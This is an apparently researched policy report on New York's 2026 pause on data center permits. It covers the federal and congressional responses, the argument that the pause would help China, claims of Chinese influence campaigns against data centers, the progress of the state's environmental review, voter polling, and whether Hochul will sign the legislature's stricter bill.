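The department's case for Grok's military importance came from a court declaration by Cameron Stanley, the chief digital and AI officer of the Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department. Stanley described Grok as one of four advanced commercial models that could support national security work, and one of three suitable for critical operations on classified networks. Stanley also credited Grok with helping American forces strike 2,000 targets in 96 hours during Operation Epic Fury, and warned that a shortage of energy or computing capacity would severely affect many of the department's tools.

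The administration cited national security as its reason for wanting to dismiss the NAACP's suit, but the Justice Department did not ask the judge to decide whether that claim was true. It argued that the Constitution gives the executive branch the power to enforce federal law, and that the government could therefore end the suit whatever its reasons.

On October 19, Judge Debra Brown allowed the government to join the case but held that the Clean Air Act did not let it dismiss the suit on its own, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). A federal appeals court had refused to put the case on hold. Four days after Brown's ruling, the government filed a complaint asking her to declare that the suit could not continue over its objection, according to Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026).

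xAI also tried to have the case dismissed, and lost on October 30. According to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026), Brown ruled that the turbines were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air pollution plan. She also found that citizen suits do not violate Article II of the Constitution, the part that sets out the president's powers. That is a bad sign for the government's complaint, which relies on Article II. Ireland (2026), in *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX's Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit*, noted that the court also affirmed the NAACP's right to sue under the Act. These rulings let the case continue. They did not decide whether xAI had broken the law.

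#### Could the same approach work in New York?

In the Mississippi dispute, the federal government sided with the state, which wanted the data center to keep running, against a private group. To help developers in New York, the administration would have to oppose the state itself. New York's pause also didn't come from a private lawsuit that the administration could seek to have dismissed.

Even a victory on appeal would be of little use against Hochul, because the government's theory concerns who may enforce federal law against an alleged polluter, while DEC is deciding whether to let a developer build. A ruling from the appeals court that covers Mississippi also wouldn't bind federal courts in New York. A victory could matter if a developer in New York built without its permits and local residents sued, because the government might then try to end their suit. Even then, the state could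 still enforce its own laws.

Some of the Justice Department's arguments could help New York. In its motion, the department quoted Mississippi's warning that the NAACP's suit would "disrupt the Clean Air Act's delicate balance of cooperative Federalism". New York could make a similar argument against a federal attempt to overrule DEC. The department would reply that it also claimed in the motion that the federal government has final authority under the Act. But that was authority to enforce pollution rules, which would not help a developer that wanted a permit.

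The national security argument would also be weaker in New York. Stanley described a model the military was already using, powered by turbines already running, but most of the large data centers the pause affects do not exist yet. The government would need to explain why the military needed a particular one and why the company could not build it in another state.

### What Congress could do

Congress could end the pause if it had the votes. Data centers serve customers across the country, so courts would very likely accept that Congress can regulate them as part of interstate commerce. Two existing laws show how far it could go:

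- For cell towers, the Telecommunications Act of 1996 mostly leaves decisions about location to local governments. But they may not effectively prohibit wireless service, and they must act on applications within a reasonable time. A similar law for data centers could leave DEC in charge of permits while forbidding an open-ended pause.
- For interstate gas pipelines, the Natural Gas Act lets FERC approve the route, and a company with FERC's approval can take the land it needs after paying for it. A similar law for data centers could override local zoning. Even for pipelines, though, states keep important powers under federal water law.

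Congress came closest to restraining the states in May 2025, when the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states and local governments for ten years from enforcing most laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Because the provision did not name data centers, people disputed whether it would have protected them from state limits.

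On a narrow reading, the ban would not have covered New York's pause, because a limit on a building's size, water use or power demand does not regulate the software inside. On a broader reading, a state that stops a company from building the computers it needs is "limiting" its AI systems. The bill's exemption for laws that streamlined permitting and zoning to help people adopt AI supports the broader reading, since it would have been unnecessary if the ban could never reach permitting and zoning laws. The narrow reading seems better for a pause like New York's, which applies to data centers whether or not they run AI, but developers would have had a serious argument for the broader one.

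The courts never had to choose, because the Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025, to remove the provision from the bill. That margin overstates the opposition, because some supporters of limiting state AI laws, including Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. The provision could also have affected state laws on subjects as different as child safety and consumer protection, so some senators who voted to remove it might support a narrower bill about data center permits.

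Later that year, Republican leaders tried to add limits on state AI laws to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. That attempt failed too. DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025) reported that both parties had criticized such proposals and that some governors had resisted them. Trump signed his December order soon afterward and included a plan for a new bill, acknowledging that he still needed Congress.

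As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding state limits on data centers. The Ratepayer Protection Act would not override them even if it passed. The nationwide pause that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposed would stop construction in many more places than Hochul's order does. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will expire, and its supporters will have to introduce a new one. The new bill would normally need 60 votes in the Senate, the requirement that stopped the Ratepayer Protection Act, unless they could attach it to a budget measure.

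## Would a pause in New York help China?

New York's pause would probably help China very little. Under middle assumptions, it would leave the United States with about 600 megawatts less data center capacity than it would otherwise have, or two weeks of expected national growth, and China would gain none of that capacity. Concern about helping China is more reasonable if many other states copy New York.

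Trump's warning about China took up only part of a sentence in his July post. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. Progress in AI depends on computing power.
2. Computing power depends on data centers.
3. A pause leaves the United States with fewer data centers, or with the same ones later.
4. China keeps building in the meantime, so it catches up or pulls ahead.

### Does progress in AI depend on data centers?

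An AI company with more computing power can train larger models, run more experiments and serve more users. Better training methods also improve AI, but researchers need computing power to find and test them.

The two countries may not be racing toward the same goal. Kyle Chan, who studies China at the Brookings Institution, testified to a House committee that Chinese policymakers wanted to put AI to practical use and were not aiming for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities (Chan, 2026). That weakens Bill Ackman's version of the argument, which was about a race for superintelligence. It weakens Trump's version less, because China could gain economic and military power from AI without winning such a race.

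Data centers also need chips, and in 2026 chips were scarce. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, called chip production "a binding constraint" on the growth of AI computing power. The International Energy Agency (IEA), in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, expected the fast memory that AI chips need to remain in short supply through at least the end of 2027. A chip can cost tens of thousands of dollars, so a company that cannot install its chips in New York has a strong reason to install them somewhere else. As long as chips are the main limit, losing a site reduces the country's computing power only slightly.

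Electricity could later become a tighter limit than chips. BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) estimates that, because of energy constraints, developers will probably build 63 gigawatts less data center capacity by 2033 than expected chip sales would fill. It also estimates that the American grid has never connected more than 10 gigawatts of new data center demand in a year. If chips become plentiful and power stays scarce, each lost site will matter more.

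### How far ahead is the United States?

The United States had 42 percent of the world's data center capacity in 2025, twice mainland China's share, according to figures from the research firm Rystad Energy in Axios (2026). Rystad's *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030* (Selvaraju, Deng and colleagues, 2026) puts China's capacity at 32 gigawatts at the end of 2025. That implies about 64 gigawatts in the United States, if Rystad counted both countries the same way.

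Other counts are lower. Data Centre Magazine (2026) gives 43.4 gigawatts in operation across the Americas, with 93.6 percent of it, or about 41 gigawatts, in the United States. It lists another 25.3 gigawatts under construction in the Americas.

China and the United States are both building data centers fast. Rystad expects China to reach 40 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2026 and 60 by 2030, while BloombergNEF expects the United States to reach 118 gigawatts by 2030 and 194 by 2035. BloombergNEF earlier counted 15.9 gigawatts under construction in the United States and 3.2 in the Asia-Pacific region. The Asia-Pacific figure probably misses many Chinese sites, since Rystad expects China to add 8 gigawatts in 2026 alone.

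#### Chips

The United States leads China by much more in AI computing power than in data center buildings. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, according to *Geopolitics of AI* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. The figure for China includes chips it makes itself.

The main reason is that the United States restricts exports of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China, whose own manufacturers are far behind. Epoch AI measures companies' output in equivalents of the H100, a chip that Nvidia began shipping in 2022. It estimates that in 2026 Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia 23 million. Huawei's main problem is a shortage of fast memory, and Epoch AI does not expect it to catch up by 2030.

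Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia with 170 megawatts of computing equipment, about half the demand of an average data center in New York's interconnection queue. The Huawei site has 7 percent of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data center.

Chinese companies also have ways around the restrictions. They can rent computing power abroad, which American rules generally permit, or buy smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total computing power. The plausible range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

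#### Electricity

China's great advantage is electricity. China used more than 10,000 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Rystad, while the United States used 4,195, according to federal figures in Energy Connects' *Record US power demand brings AI-energy nexus into sharp focus*. China's power plants have a total capacity of 3,750 gigawatts, more than double the American total.

The gap is likely to grow. China will add more than six times as much generating capacity as the United States over the next five years, according to a BloombergNEF estimate in Al Jazeera's *China’s secret weapon in AI race with US*. Goldman Sachs expects China to have about 400 gigawatts of spare generating capacity by 2030, triple what all the world's data centers are likely to need, according to Energy Connects' *Goldman Sees China Power Push Giving It Edge Over US* (2025).

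*Trump says every AI plant being built in US will be self-sustaining* (Schemmel, 2025) reported that in December 2025 Trump called a Wall Street Journal report on China's lead in generating capacity "WRONG" and said that American AI companies were building their own power plants. *Spurred by data centers, gas turbine capacity soars in the U.S* (Jaffe, 2026) reported that the United States had overtaken China in planned gas-fired capacity, with 189 gigawatts in development. But only 52 gigawatts were under construction, including 16.9 for data centers.

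China has plenty of electricity but too few chips, while American companies have most of the chips and increasingly struggle to find electricity. A pause in New York does nothing to ease China's chip shortage. It could matter more in the 2030s if China learns to make competitive chips in large numbers, because China could then expand quickly while American companies were still looking for electricity.

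Forecasts of China's data center growth vary widely. Rystad expects the country's data centers to use 289 terawatt-hours in 2030, while the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects about 774, according to the IET, a British engineering institution. Even if the 60 gigawatts of capacity in Rystad's forecast ran at full power all year, they would use only 526 terawatt-hours, so Wood Mackenzie must expect China to build much more.

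### How much capacity would the pause cost?

Nobody has measured the effect of New York's pause on national capacity, but a simple formula gives a rough idea:

capacity lost = capacity developers have requested × share they would build × share the pause catches × share that does not move to another state

Developers had requested nearly 12 gigawatts in New York by May 2026, according to Hochul's order. The other three numbers are assumptions:

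| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity requested | 12 GW | 12 GW | 12 GW |
| Share developers would build | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| Share of that the pause catches | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Share of that which does not move to another state | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| **Capacity lost or delayed** | **72 MW** | **600 MW** | **3 GW** |
| Compared with the 2030 national forecast | 0.06% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
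| Equivalent national growth | 2 days | 2 weeks | 10 weeks |

The last row is based on growth of about 15 gigawatts a year, the average in BloombergNEF's forecast for 2030 to 2035, when many of the queued projects would open. BloombergNEF found that the biggest technology companies take 5.3 years to develop a data center and other developers take 8.4.

The middle assumption for the share that developers would build is close to NYISO's expectation that up to 23 percent of its queue will be in use by 2040. The high assumption is generous. *Made in China, Fueled by the Gulf* (TechInsights, 2026) cites an April Bloomberg report that up to half of the American data centers planned for 2026 might face delays or cancellation. Those projects were much further along than most of New York's.

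The pause probably applies to most of the capacity, but the low and middle assumptions allow for some being exempt, either because the data centers are smaller or because the projects had already finished their paperwork.

The share of New York's projects that would not move to another state is the hardest to estimate. No developer had publicly left New York over the order by early December, but a company can shift a project without a public departure by building more at a site it already has elsewhere. If Trump is right that Texas, Florida and other states are eager to take New York's projects, this share is close to zero, and so is the loss to the country. The share would be higher if those states ran short of power, because a project that moved to Texas might then take a grid connection from another project there.

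Even the high estimate for New York is small compared with the uncertainty in national forecasts. Between December 2025 and July 2026, BloombergNEF raised its national forecast for 2030 by 52 percent, or about 40 gigawatts, which is more than 13 times the high estimate.

#### Delay and permanent loss

Most of the capacity the table counts as lost might only be delayed. In the middle case, if the pause lasted a year and every developer then went ahead, the country would be up to 600 megawatts short for about a year and would then catch up. If one in four of those projects never resumed, the permanent loss would be 150 megawatts, about 1 percent of a year's growth in national capacity.

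The delay could also be shorter than the pause. Developers typically spend three to six years on a project before construction starts, and while DEC holds their applications they can still buy land, arrange financing and wait for grid studies.

A data center that opens a year late can also use newer chips. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that rate, a loss equal to 1 percent of the computing power added in one year would equal only 0.4 percent of that added the next year. This growth also makes timing matter more to companies competing to release the best model, since a rival with more chips today can train its next model sooner. But if the contest with China depends on the next two or three years, few of the New York projects waiting for permits would open in time to affect it.

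#### Compared with selling chips to China

Even if New York's pause sets the United States back, it does not increase China's supply of chips, whereas federal export policy can. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

At about a kilowatt each, those chips would fill 3 gigawatts of data centers. That equals the high estimate of New York's loss and is five times the middle estimate. Nvidia was preparing to export H200s to China in April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Someone mainly concerned about China's progress in AI should worry more about those sales than about permits in New York.

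### What if other states copy New York?

The argument about China is stronger if other states follow New York. Joseph Hoefer, the chief AI officer at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, told Long and Webb that the industry's real worry "isn't New York specifically, it is the precedent." He argued that if a state as large as New York could stop issuing permits, developers had to assume it could happen anywhere. Kevin Frazier of the Abundance Institute had the same worry.

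A precedent would mainly change the last number in the formula. A developer who cannot build in New York can look in 49 other states, but each new pause would leave fewer. Pauses in a few states with a lot of spare power could matter more than pauses in a dozen with little. Financing might also cost more everywhere if lenders thought any state could suddenly stop a project.

Some Democrats share this concern. Representative Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, who co-chairs the House Democratic Commission on AI, said that a blanket moratorium would "hand AI over to China and let them beat us". Long and Webb reported his remark as an objection to a federal pause, which Representative Frank Pallone, a senior New Jersey Democrat, had endorsed. Gottheimer's warning applies much more to a national pause than to New York's.

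Even a national pause, though serious, would not immediately give China the lead. By Rystad's figures, the United States had about 32 gigawatts more data center capacity than China at the end of 2025. If the United States stopped adding capacity and China kept adding 8 gigawatts a year, China would need four years to catch up. Matching American computing power would probably take longer, because China is short of chips and American companies could still put newer chips in their existing buildings. But American companies would run short of capacity for new models and customers long before China caught up.

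The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, lends some support to the worry about precedent, describing the American lead as "fragile" because constraints from grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition are all tightening. But opposition was already spreading before Hochul signed her order. Lawmakers in 15 states had introduced moratorium bills, and dozens of towns and counties had passed moratoriums of their own. In the first quarter of 2026, local opposition delayed or blocked at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion, according to The Next Web.

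To show that New York had set a harmful precedent, critics would need evidence of several kinds:

- Governors or legislators in other states would have to cite New York's order or copy its terms, preferably in states that had shown little interest in a pause before July 14.
- Some of those states would have to be major data center markets, such as Virginia or Texas.
- Developers would have to reduce the total amount they planned to build in the United States, rather than moving it around.

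The last kind of evidence matters most to the argument about China, and there was none in the first days after the order. BloombergNEF published its higher forecast on July 21, a week after the signing, but had probably done most of the work before the order was signed. Its next forecast will be a better test. Whether other states followed New York is a separate question, because a state could do so without reducing the national total.

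### Is building more slowly a bad thing?

Senator Bernie Sanders rejects the assumption that faster is better. On the day Hochul signed the order, he said that "maybe we better slow the process up" to understand what AI will do to the economy, privacy and children's mental health, and mentioned "existential threats". If AI is that dangerous, building it quickly could harm Americans even when they build it before China does.

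One objection to a pause is that China might not slow down too. Americans would then face many of the same dangers from Chinese AI, with less influence over how companies develop it. An agreement between the two countries could address this, but one state's permit rules cannot. If New York's pause costs the country only two weeks of growth, that also weakens Sanders's argument as well as Trump's, because lawmakers would gain almost no extra time to understand AI. Sanders's argument therefore supports the nationwide pause he has proposed better than it supports Hochul's order.

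Another reply is that the industry cannot keep building without public consent. Only 26 percent of American voters supported data centers in a poll by the research firm Public First, the lowest share among 15 large countries, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump denies China is funding data center opposition movement in US* (2026). The IEA also listed community resistance among the pressures on the industry, along with shortages of chips and grid connections.

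On this view, a year spent writing rules could save time by preventing longer fights over individual projects. Vice President JD Vance nearly agreed with the premise. Gizmodo's *Trump to Communities Fighting Data Centers* reports that on August 31 he blamed higher utility bills for 99 percent of the backlash and said data centers would not be very controversial if they put power back into the grid.

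There is little evidence that a pause makes people more willing to accept data centers. It could instead convince them that data centers are dangerous, and New York's new rules might not satisfy opponents who care more about noise, farmland or AI itself than about electricity bills. The argument that a pause builds public consent would be stronger if towns that had rejected data centers began accepting them under clearer rules.

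### Did China stir up the opposition?

Some Republicans and data center investors claim China is behind the opposition to data centers. In May 2026, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said places trying to build data centers were "getting bombarded" with foreign propaganda, according to WIRED's *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers*. In June, Republican leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote to the White House and the FBI about foreign campaigns. Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas asked the Justice Department to investigate.

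Much of this relied on a report by the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a cryptocurrency advocacy group. In it, the institute accuses Chinese and Russian state media of campaigning against American data centers. It also claims that a network of American nonprofits funded by the businessman Neville Roy Singham is aligned with the Chinese Communist Party, and that foreign billionaires have put more than $2 billion into groups that oppose data centers.

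This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Some of the state media stories were about rising energy costs and the backlash itself, which American news outlets had covered many times. A donation to a group that opposes data centers may have paid for something else, and a donation from a foreign billionaire doesn't show that the Chinese government was involved. Kevin O'Leary, an investor developing a data center in Utah, blamed China for the opposition to his project but later acknowledged that he had no evidence. Two Utah groups sued him for defamation.

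The Washington Examiner reported that Trump himself rejected the claim on June 4, at a White House event on coal, but the remarks it quoted were less direct than its headline. Trump said of China that "they do things to us, and we do things to them", then talked about phone tapping.

#### The fake accounts

Better evidence of Chinese activity appeared the following week. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described a group of ChatGPT accounts that the company had banned. Their users asked in Chinese for comments and comic strips blaming data centers for higher electricity bills. Fake accounts then posted this material on X. OpenAI concluded that the operators probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients.

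Most of the posts got little or no response. OpenAI put the campaign in the lowest category of a standard scale for such operations, meaning it stayed on one platform and did not spread. OpenAI also concluded that the campaign had not shifted public opinion, which is more believable because the company depends on data centers and had an interest in discrediting the opposition to them.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD 2026), a think tank that favors a tough policy on China, pointed out that in 2022 China ran accounts that posed as Texans and opposed plants for processing rare earths, metals whose supply China dominates. This precedent makes it plausible that Beijing would also try to obstruct American data centers, though a contractor's failed posts are weak evidence of how much China's leaders care.

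In August, X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. Only 200 of them, or 0.1 percent, had posted in ways that could manipulate the debate over AI and energy, according to Nitzberg's *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging* (2026).

Darren Linvill, who studies disinformation at Clemson University, searched for a hashtag visible in X's screenshots and found 90 posts, all from January. He identified at least 59 accounts whose posts had received no engagement and called the episode a "non-story" (Stan, 2026, *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience*). OpenAI had listed the same hashtag, "capacityauction", in its June report, so X had probably rediscovered part of the same campaign. Several posts were about the capacity auction run by PJM, which does not serve New York.

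Other researchers think the opposition is mainly American. Graphika, a company that analyzes social media, spent a year tracking posts about data centers and told WIRED that "domestic US actors" were leading the conversation. It found a few suspicious networks, including Facebook pages that were often run by people in Bangladesh and may have existed only to make money.

Chan was more cautious, saying that Chinese efforts were worth tracking but that he would want more evidence before estimating their effect, according to *China Didn't Make Americans Hate Data Centers* (2026). The writer Andy Masley, in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, still allowed that fringe groups with foreign funding might have helped local residents block a data center in one or two places.

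None of this evidence suggests that China influenced Hochul or New York's legislature. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, who had once boasted about his state's data centers, acknowledged that most opponents were not motivated by Chinese propaganda.

On August 31, four days after X's announcement, Trump wrote that China "could not be happier with this anti Data Center movement." He was describing who would benefit from the opposition, not who had started it, so the post did not contradict what he had said in June.

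## What has happened in New York since?

Trump's demand had no visible effect on New York's policy. Hochul kept the pause, advertised it in her reelection campaign and won by about 20 points. The pause cannot end until a statewide review is finished, and in early December 2026 that review was still at an early stage.

Most of the pressure on Hochul since July has come from people who want her to sign the legislature's stricter bill. She had not signed it by early December, but that is weak evidence that Trump influenced her, because she was already unenthusiastic about statewide restrictions in June.

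### Have state agencies met their deadlines?

The state held a required technical conference on time and published its guide for host towns on or soon after the due date. It is unclear whether DPS met its other deadlines.

| Task | Due | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Community Investment Framework | September 12, 2026 | Published by September 16 |
| Interconnection working group | September 12, 2026 | Unclear |
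| DPS report on connecting large users | October 12 or December 11, 2026 | Unclear |
| Technical conference | December 31, 2026 | Held on October 28 |
| DPS staff white paper | February 12, 2027 | Not yet due |
| DEC report on water withdrawals | July 14, 2027 | Not yet due |
| Final environmental impact statement | No deadline | Draft scope published in September |

Empire State Development published an outline of the Community Investment Framework in July and took comments until August 13. Hodgson Russ' *New York State Issues Data Center Community Investment Framework Policy Outline* (2026) gave the final version's due date as September 12, a Saturday. *Gov. Hochul introduces 'Community Investment Framework' for AI data centers* (Beam, 2026) reported its release the following Wednesday, so the agency was at most four days late. The watchdog group Reinvent Albany gave the due date as November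 in *Recommendations for ESD's Community Investment Framework for Governor's Data Center Moratorium* (2026), which would make the agency early.

The framework could give communities more power in negotiations, according to BKReader's *New York Unveils Data Center Investment Framework*. But it consists of suggestions. Groups that commented on the outline disagreed about what towns should ask for. Reinvent Albany wanted the money to go to community-wide measures rather than "goodies to buy off individual residents". The Building Decarbonization Coalition's *Data Center Community Investment Fund Framework* (2026), which 46 other organizations signed, asked the state to let communities spend it on home improvements such as heat pumps, batteries and rooftop solar.

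Two law firms disagree about when DPS had to report on connecting large users. Phillips Lytle (2026) describes a review of how transmission owners study these projects, with a report due within 90 days, which would be October 12 if counted from the signing. Hodgson Russ describes a report on the working group's findings, due 90 days after the 60-day deadline for forming the group, which would be December 11.

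The conference and white paper deadlines come from the older proceeding on large electricity users, whose timetable Mondaq published. DPS could meet both deadlines and still be far from finishing the environmental review.

#### The requirements announced in September

In September, Hochul also announced new requirements on transparency, safety and incident reporting. They probably concern the RAISE Act, a New York law that requires developers of the most advanced AI models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. If so, they apply to what companies do with their models and have little to do with where companies build data centers or how much power the buildings use. *Hochul Adds New Restrictions to Data Center Development in New York* (Hallum, 2026) instead described them as rules for data center developers and operators.

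### What will the statewide review study?

The review begins with a scoping document, which lists what the environmental impact statement will cover. The Public Service Commission released a draft in mid-September. DPS cannot study anything that the final version leaves out, according to the New York State Senate's *Legislators Urge PSC To Allow More Time For Public Comment* (2026).

The draft covers effects on electricity customers, water supplies, air quality, noise and public health, according to *New York data center review will examine utility costs* (2026). Environmental groups still called it too narrow, objecting that the state planned to study the effects of changing how large users connect to the grid. The Natural Resources Defense Council complained on its campaign page, *Protect New York from Data Center Threats*, that the draft left out the effects of building and running data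 centers.

The difference could matter a great deal to a town, because only a study of the data centers themselves would help its planning board decide how close to homes a company may build. That study would cover how loud a 500-megawatt facility is and how far away people can hear it. A study of connection rules might instead cover whether a new rule would make an area noisier by attracting more data centers.

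Twenty-four groups asked the commission on November 4 to widen the review and give DEC and the state's Department of Health a defined role in it, according to readMedia's *Protect New Yorkers From AI Data Centers!* (2026), a press release from the environmental law group Earthjustice. New York City's government also criticized the draft.

#### How much time should the public have?

The commission first gave the public 30 days to comment, until October 20. Four days before that deadline, 56 legislators led by State Senator Liz Krueger and Assemblymember Anna Kelles asked for 120 days and five public hearings, which would be closer to what the legislature's bill requires. Kelles had welcomed Hochul's order in July as "a step in the right direction" in *Data Center Moratorium Executive Order Response*. By October she was warning that questions left out of the scope "may never receive the scrutiny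 they deserve."

The commission extended the period by only two weeks, to November 4, the day after the election. At a rally described in readMedia's *STOP THE RUSH TO BUILD AI DATA CENTERS!* (2026), advocates called the process a "rush job" and urged the state to model it on its review of fracking, a method of extracting natural gas. That review began in 2008 and ended with a ban in 2015, a precedent that would alarm developers.

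The pause lasts until the review ends, so the wider review that some groups want would probably prolong it. Nearly five months after the signing, DPS still had to settle the scope, write a draft statement, take comments on it, hold a hearing and write the final statement and findings. Hochul's one-year estimate could still prove right, but only if the remaining steps went faster than the first.

#### Where would the power come from?

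Environmental groups were also unhappy with the technical conference on October 28. Earthjustice said in readMedia's *Experts and Advocates Tell Hochul* (2026) that presenters assumed fossil fuels would power new data centers until 2035–2040. On November 16, Earthjustice asked the commission to hold a second conference on renewable energy.

The Sierra Club, another environmental group, wants the state to examine data centers that generate their own electricity. In a November report, it estimated that proposed gas plants directly serving American data centers could emit up to 510 million tons of carbon dioxide a year. That is three times the 170 million tons the group expected data centers on the grid to add by 2030. *New York reviews AI data centers as report warns of a rush* (2026) noted that the larger figure assumes developers build the plants and run them as modeled. The Sierra Club also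 acknowledged that the utility forecasts it used may include speculative projects and duplicate requests.

Even if the estimate is much too high, the concern is relevant to the policy that Trump and Hochul share. A company that builds its own gas plant would meet Trump's demand that data centers pay for their own power, and it might spare ratepayers the cost of new supply, but the plant's neighbors would still breathe the exhaust.

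### What did voters think of the pause?

In a Siena Poll (2026) of 811 likely New York voters, conducted from August 3 to 6, 52 percent called the pause the right decision and 25 percent disagreed. Majorities both upstate and downstate supported it.

| Group | Called the pause the right decision |
|---|---|
| All likely voters | 52% |
| Democrats | 61% |
| Independents | 51% |
| Republicans | 40% |

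Three weeks after Trump told New York to reverse the pause, only 27 percent of Republicans in Siena's poll thought it was wrong. The margin of error for Republicans alone is larger than the 4 to 5 points for the whole poll, so their result is less certain than the statewide one. Trump may have turned some Republicans against the pause, though not most of them, but Siena had no earlier poll on the question for comparison.

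Siena's summary of the results calls the pause a "one-year moratorium", but the order has no end date. Some voters who supported a year's delay might have been less keen on an open-ended one.

Distrust of AI may explain part of the support. In the same poll, 52 percent of voters had an unfavorable view of AI and 29 percent had a favorable one. Voters could support the pause because they dislike AI, even if they care little about grid upgrades, Hochul's main stated reason for it.

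### Did the pause win Hochul the election?

On November 3, Hochul beat Bruce Blakeman, the Trump-endorsed Republican executive of Nassau County on Long Island, by 1.2 million votes. That was triple her 2022 margin, according to *Gov. Hochul won with a mandate from voters* (Campbell, 2026). She increased her share of the vote in all 62 counties and won eight that she had lost in 2022, including Nassau.

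Earthjustice's New York policy advocate, Liz Moran, said the election "confirmed" that Hochul was right to impose the pause. Hochul's win shows that the pause did not lose her the election, but there are several reasons to doubt that it was why she won.

- Democrats did well across the country, including in traditionally Republican states. In an October poll by Marist University, 47 percent of likely New York voters said their vote for Congress was mostly a vote against Trump, and 18 percent said it was mostly a vote for him.
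- A Democrat had won by even more in the last midterm election under Trump. Governor Andrew Cuomo was reelected by 23 points in 2018, when New York had no data center pause.
- Hochul campaigned on the cost of living as a whole. Her advertisements also promoted free school meals and energy rebates of up to $200, which reached millions of voters shortly before the election. Others attacked Blakeman for his loyalty to Trump.
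- Many people who liked the pause did not like Hochul. In Siena's August poll, 40 percent of Republicans approved of the pause but only 9 percent supported her, so at least 31 percent of Republicans approved of it without planning to vote for her.

Hochul got no obvious boost in the polls after the signing, either. Siena found her leading by 20 points among registered voters in June and by 10 among likely voters in August. Because the two polls surveyed different groups, the smaller lead does not show that the pause hurt her, but it does not suggest that the pause helped.

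After the election, Hochul said voters wanted her to work on affordability, housing, energy, climate change and child care. If she had data centers in mind, she presumably counted them under energy or affordability. The pause may still have won her some votes, but separating its effect from that of other issues would take a survey asking voters how much it mattered to them.

The election removed the best chance of a quick reversal. Blakeman, who opposed a statewide pause, could have withdrawn the order in January if he had won. Hochul can still withdraw it, but she would be abandoning a policy that she advertised to voters and that a majority of them supported.

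### Will Hochul sign the legislature's bill?

Hochul has until the end of December to act on the Responsible Data Center Development Act. Legislators passed more than 750 bills in 2026, and in September *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul* (Hughes, 2026) put this one at the top of those awaiting her decision. *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far Enough* (Dalban, 2026) reported that the bill was still on its way to her desk on December 2, and no decision was known as of early December.

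#### The case for signing

State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, the bill's Senate sponsor, supported Hochul's moratorium order in July but by late August was urging her to sign the bill as well, according to *Gonzalez urges Hochul to sign broader data center bill* (2026). Gonzalez spoke at a rally for the bill on December 2. Lawmakers argued that the moratorium did not go far enough, and many upstate residents and environmental advocates agreed.

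Supporters point first to the bill's lower threshold, which would cover many projects too small for the order. The bill would also settle some complaints about the review by assigning the study to DEC and requiring a longer comment period and more hearings.

Unlike Hochul's order, the bill could also affect data centers that are already running. Burns (2026) reported in *Behind the New York data center pause is legislation* that the bill's rules might affect those with water-intensive cooling. A law would also last longer than an executive order, which a governor can withdraw at any time.

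Opposition to particular projects has added to the pressure on Hochul. About 200 people gathered in Lansing to urge her to sign the broader data center bill, according to *Pressure builds on Hochul to sign broader data center bill* (2026). TeraWulf, which plans a data center there, scheduled an open house for December 1, so it had not dropped the project despite the pause.

#### The case against signing

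The law firm Cuddy & Feder argued that Hochul's order made signing the bill unnecessary. That is reasonable for the largest projects, which the order already covers, but the argument does not apply to data centers between 20 and 50 megawatts or to the bill's lasting rules on renewable power and labor.

Other opponents object to different parts of the bill. Ken Pokalsky of the Business Council of New York State criticized its "expansive and unworkable mandates," News From The States reported. Ed Nadeau, president of the New York State Pipe Trades Association, objected only to the construction work its members would lose during the 12-month pause.

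Hochul could therefore compromise by signing the bill if legislators agree to amend it in January, a common arrangement in New York. Removing the pause and keeping the other rules would satisfy Nadeau, and Hochul's own order would still hold up the largest projects. This would do little for the Business Council, which objects to the rules.

CenterState CEO, a business group in central New York, proposed an enforceable framework instead of a moratorium in *NY Doesn't Need a Moratorium to Say No to Data Centers*. It pointed to the state's program for semiconductor factories, which sets environmental and community investment standards. The state can refuse subsidies to a chipmaker that won't meet those standards, but it would have less influence over a data center company that didn't need a subsidy.

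#### The prediction of a veto

In July, Hodgson Russ predicted that Hochul would probably veto the bill by the end of the year, because she had issued the order instead of acting on the bill. Her office's complaint that the bill was complex and needed more work also suggests a veto. But the firm made its prediction before the August poll and the election, and it did not discuss an amended bill. A veto of the original text still seems more likely than an unconditional signature.

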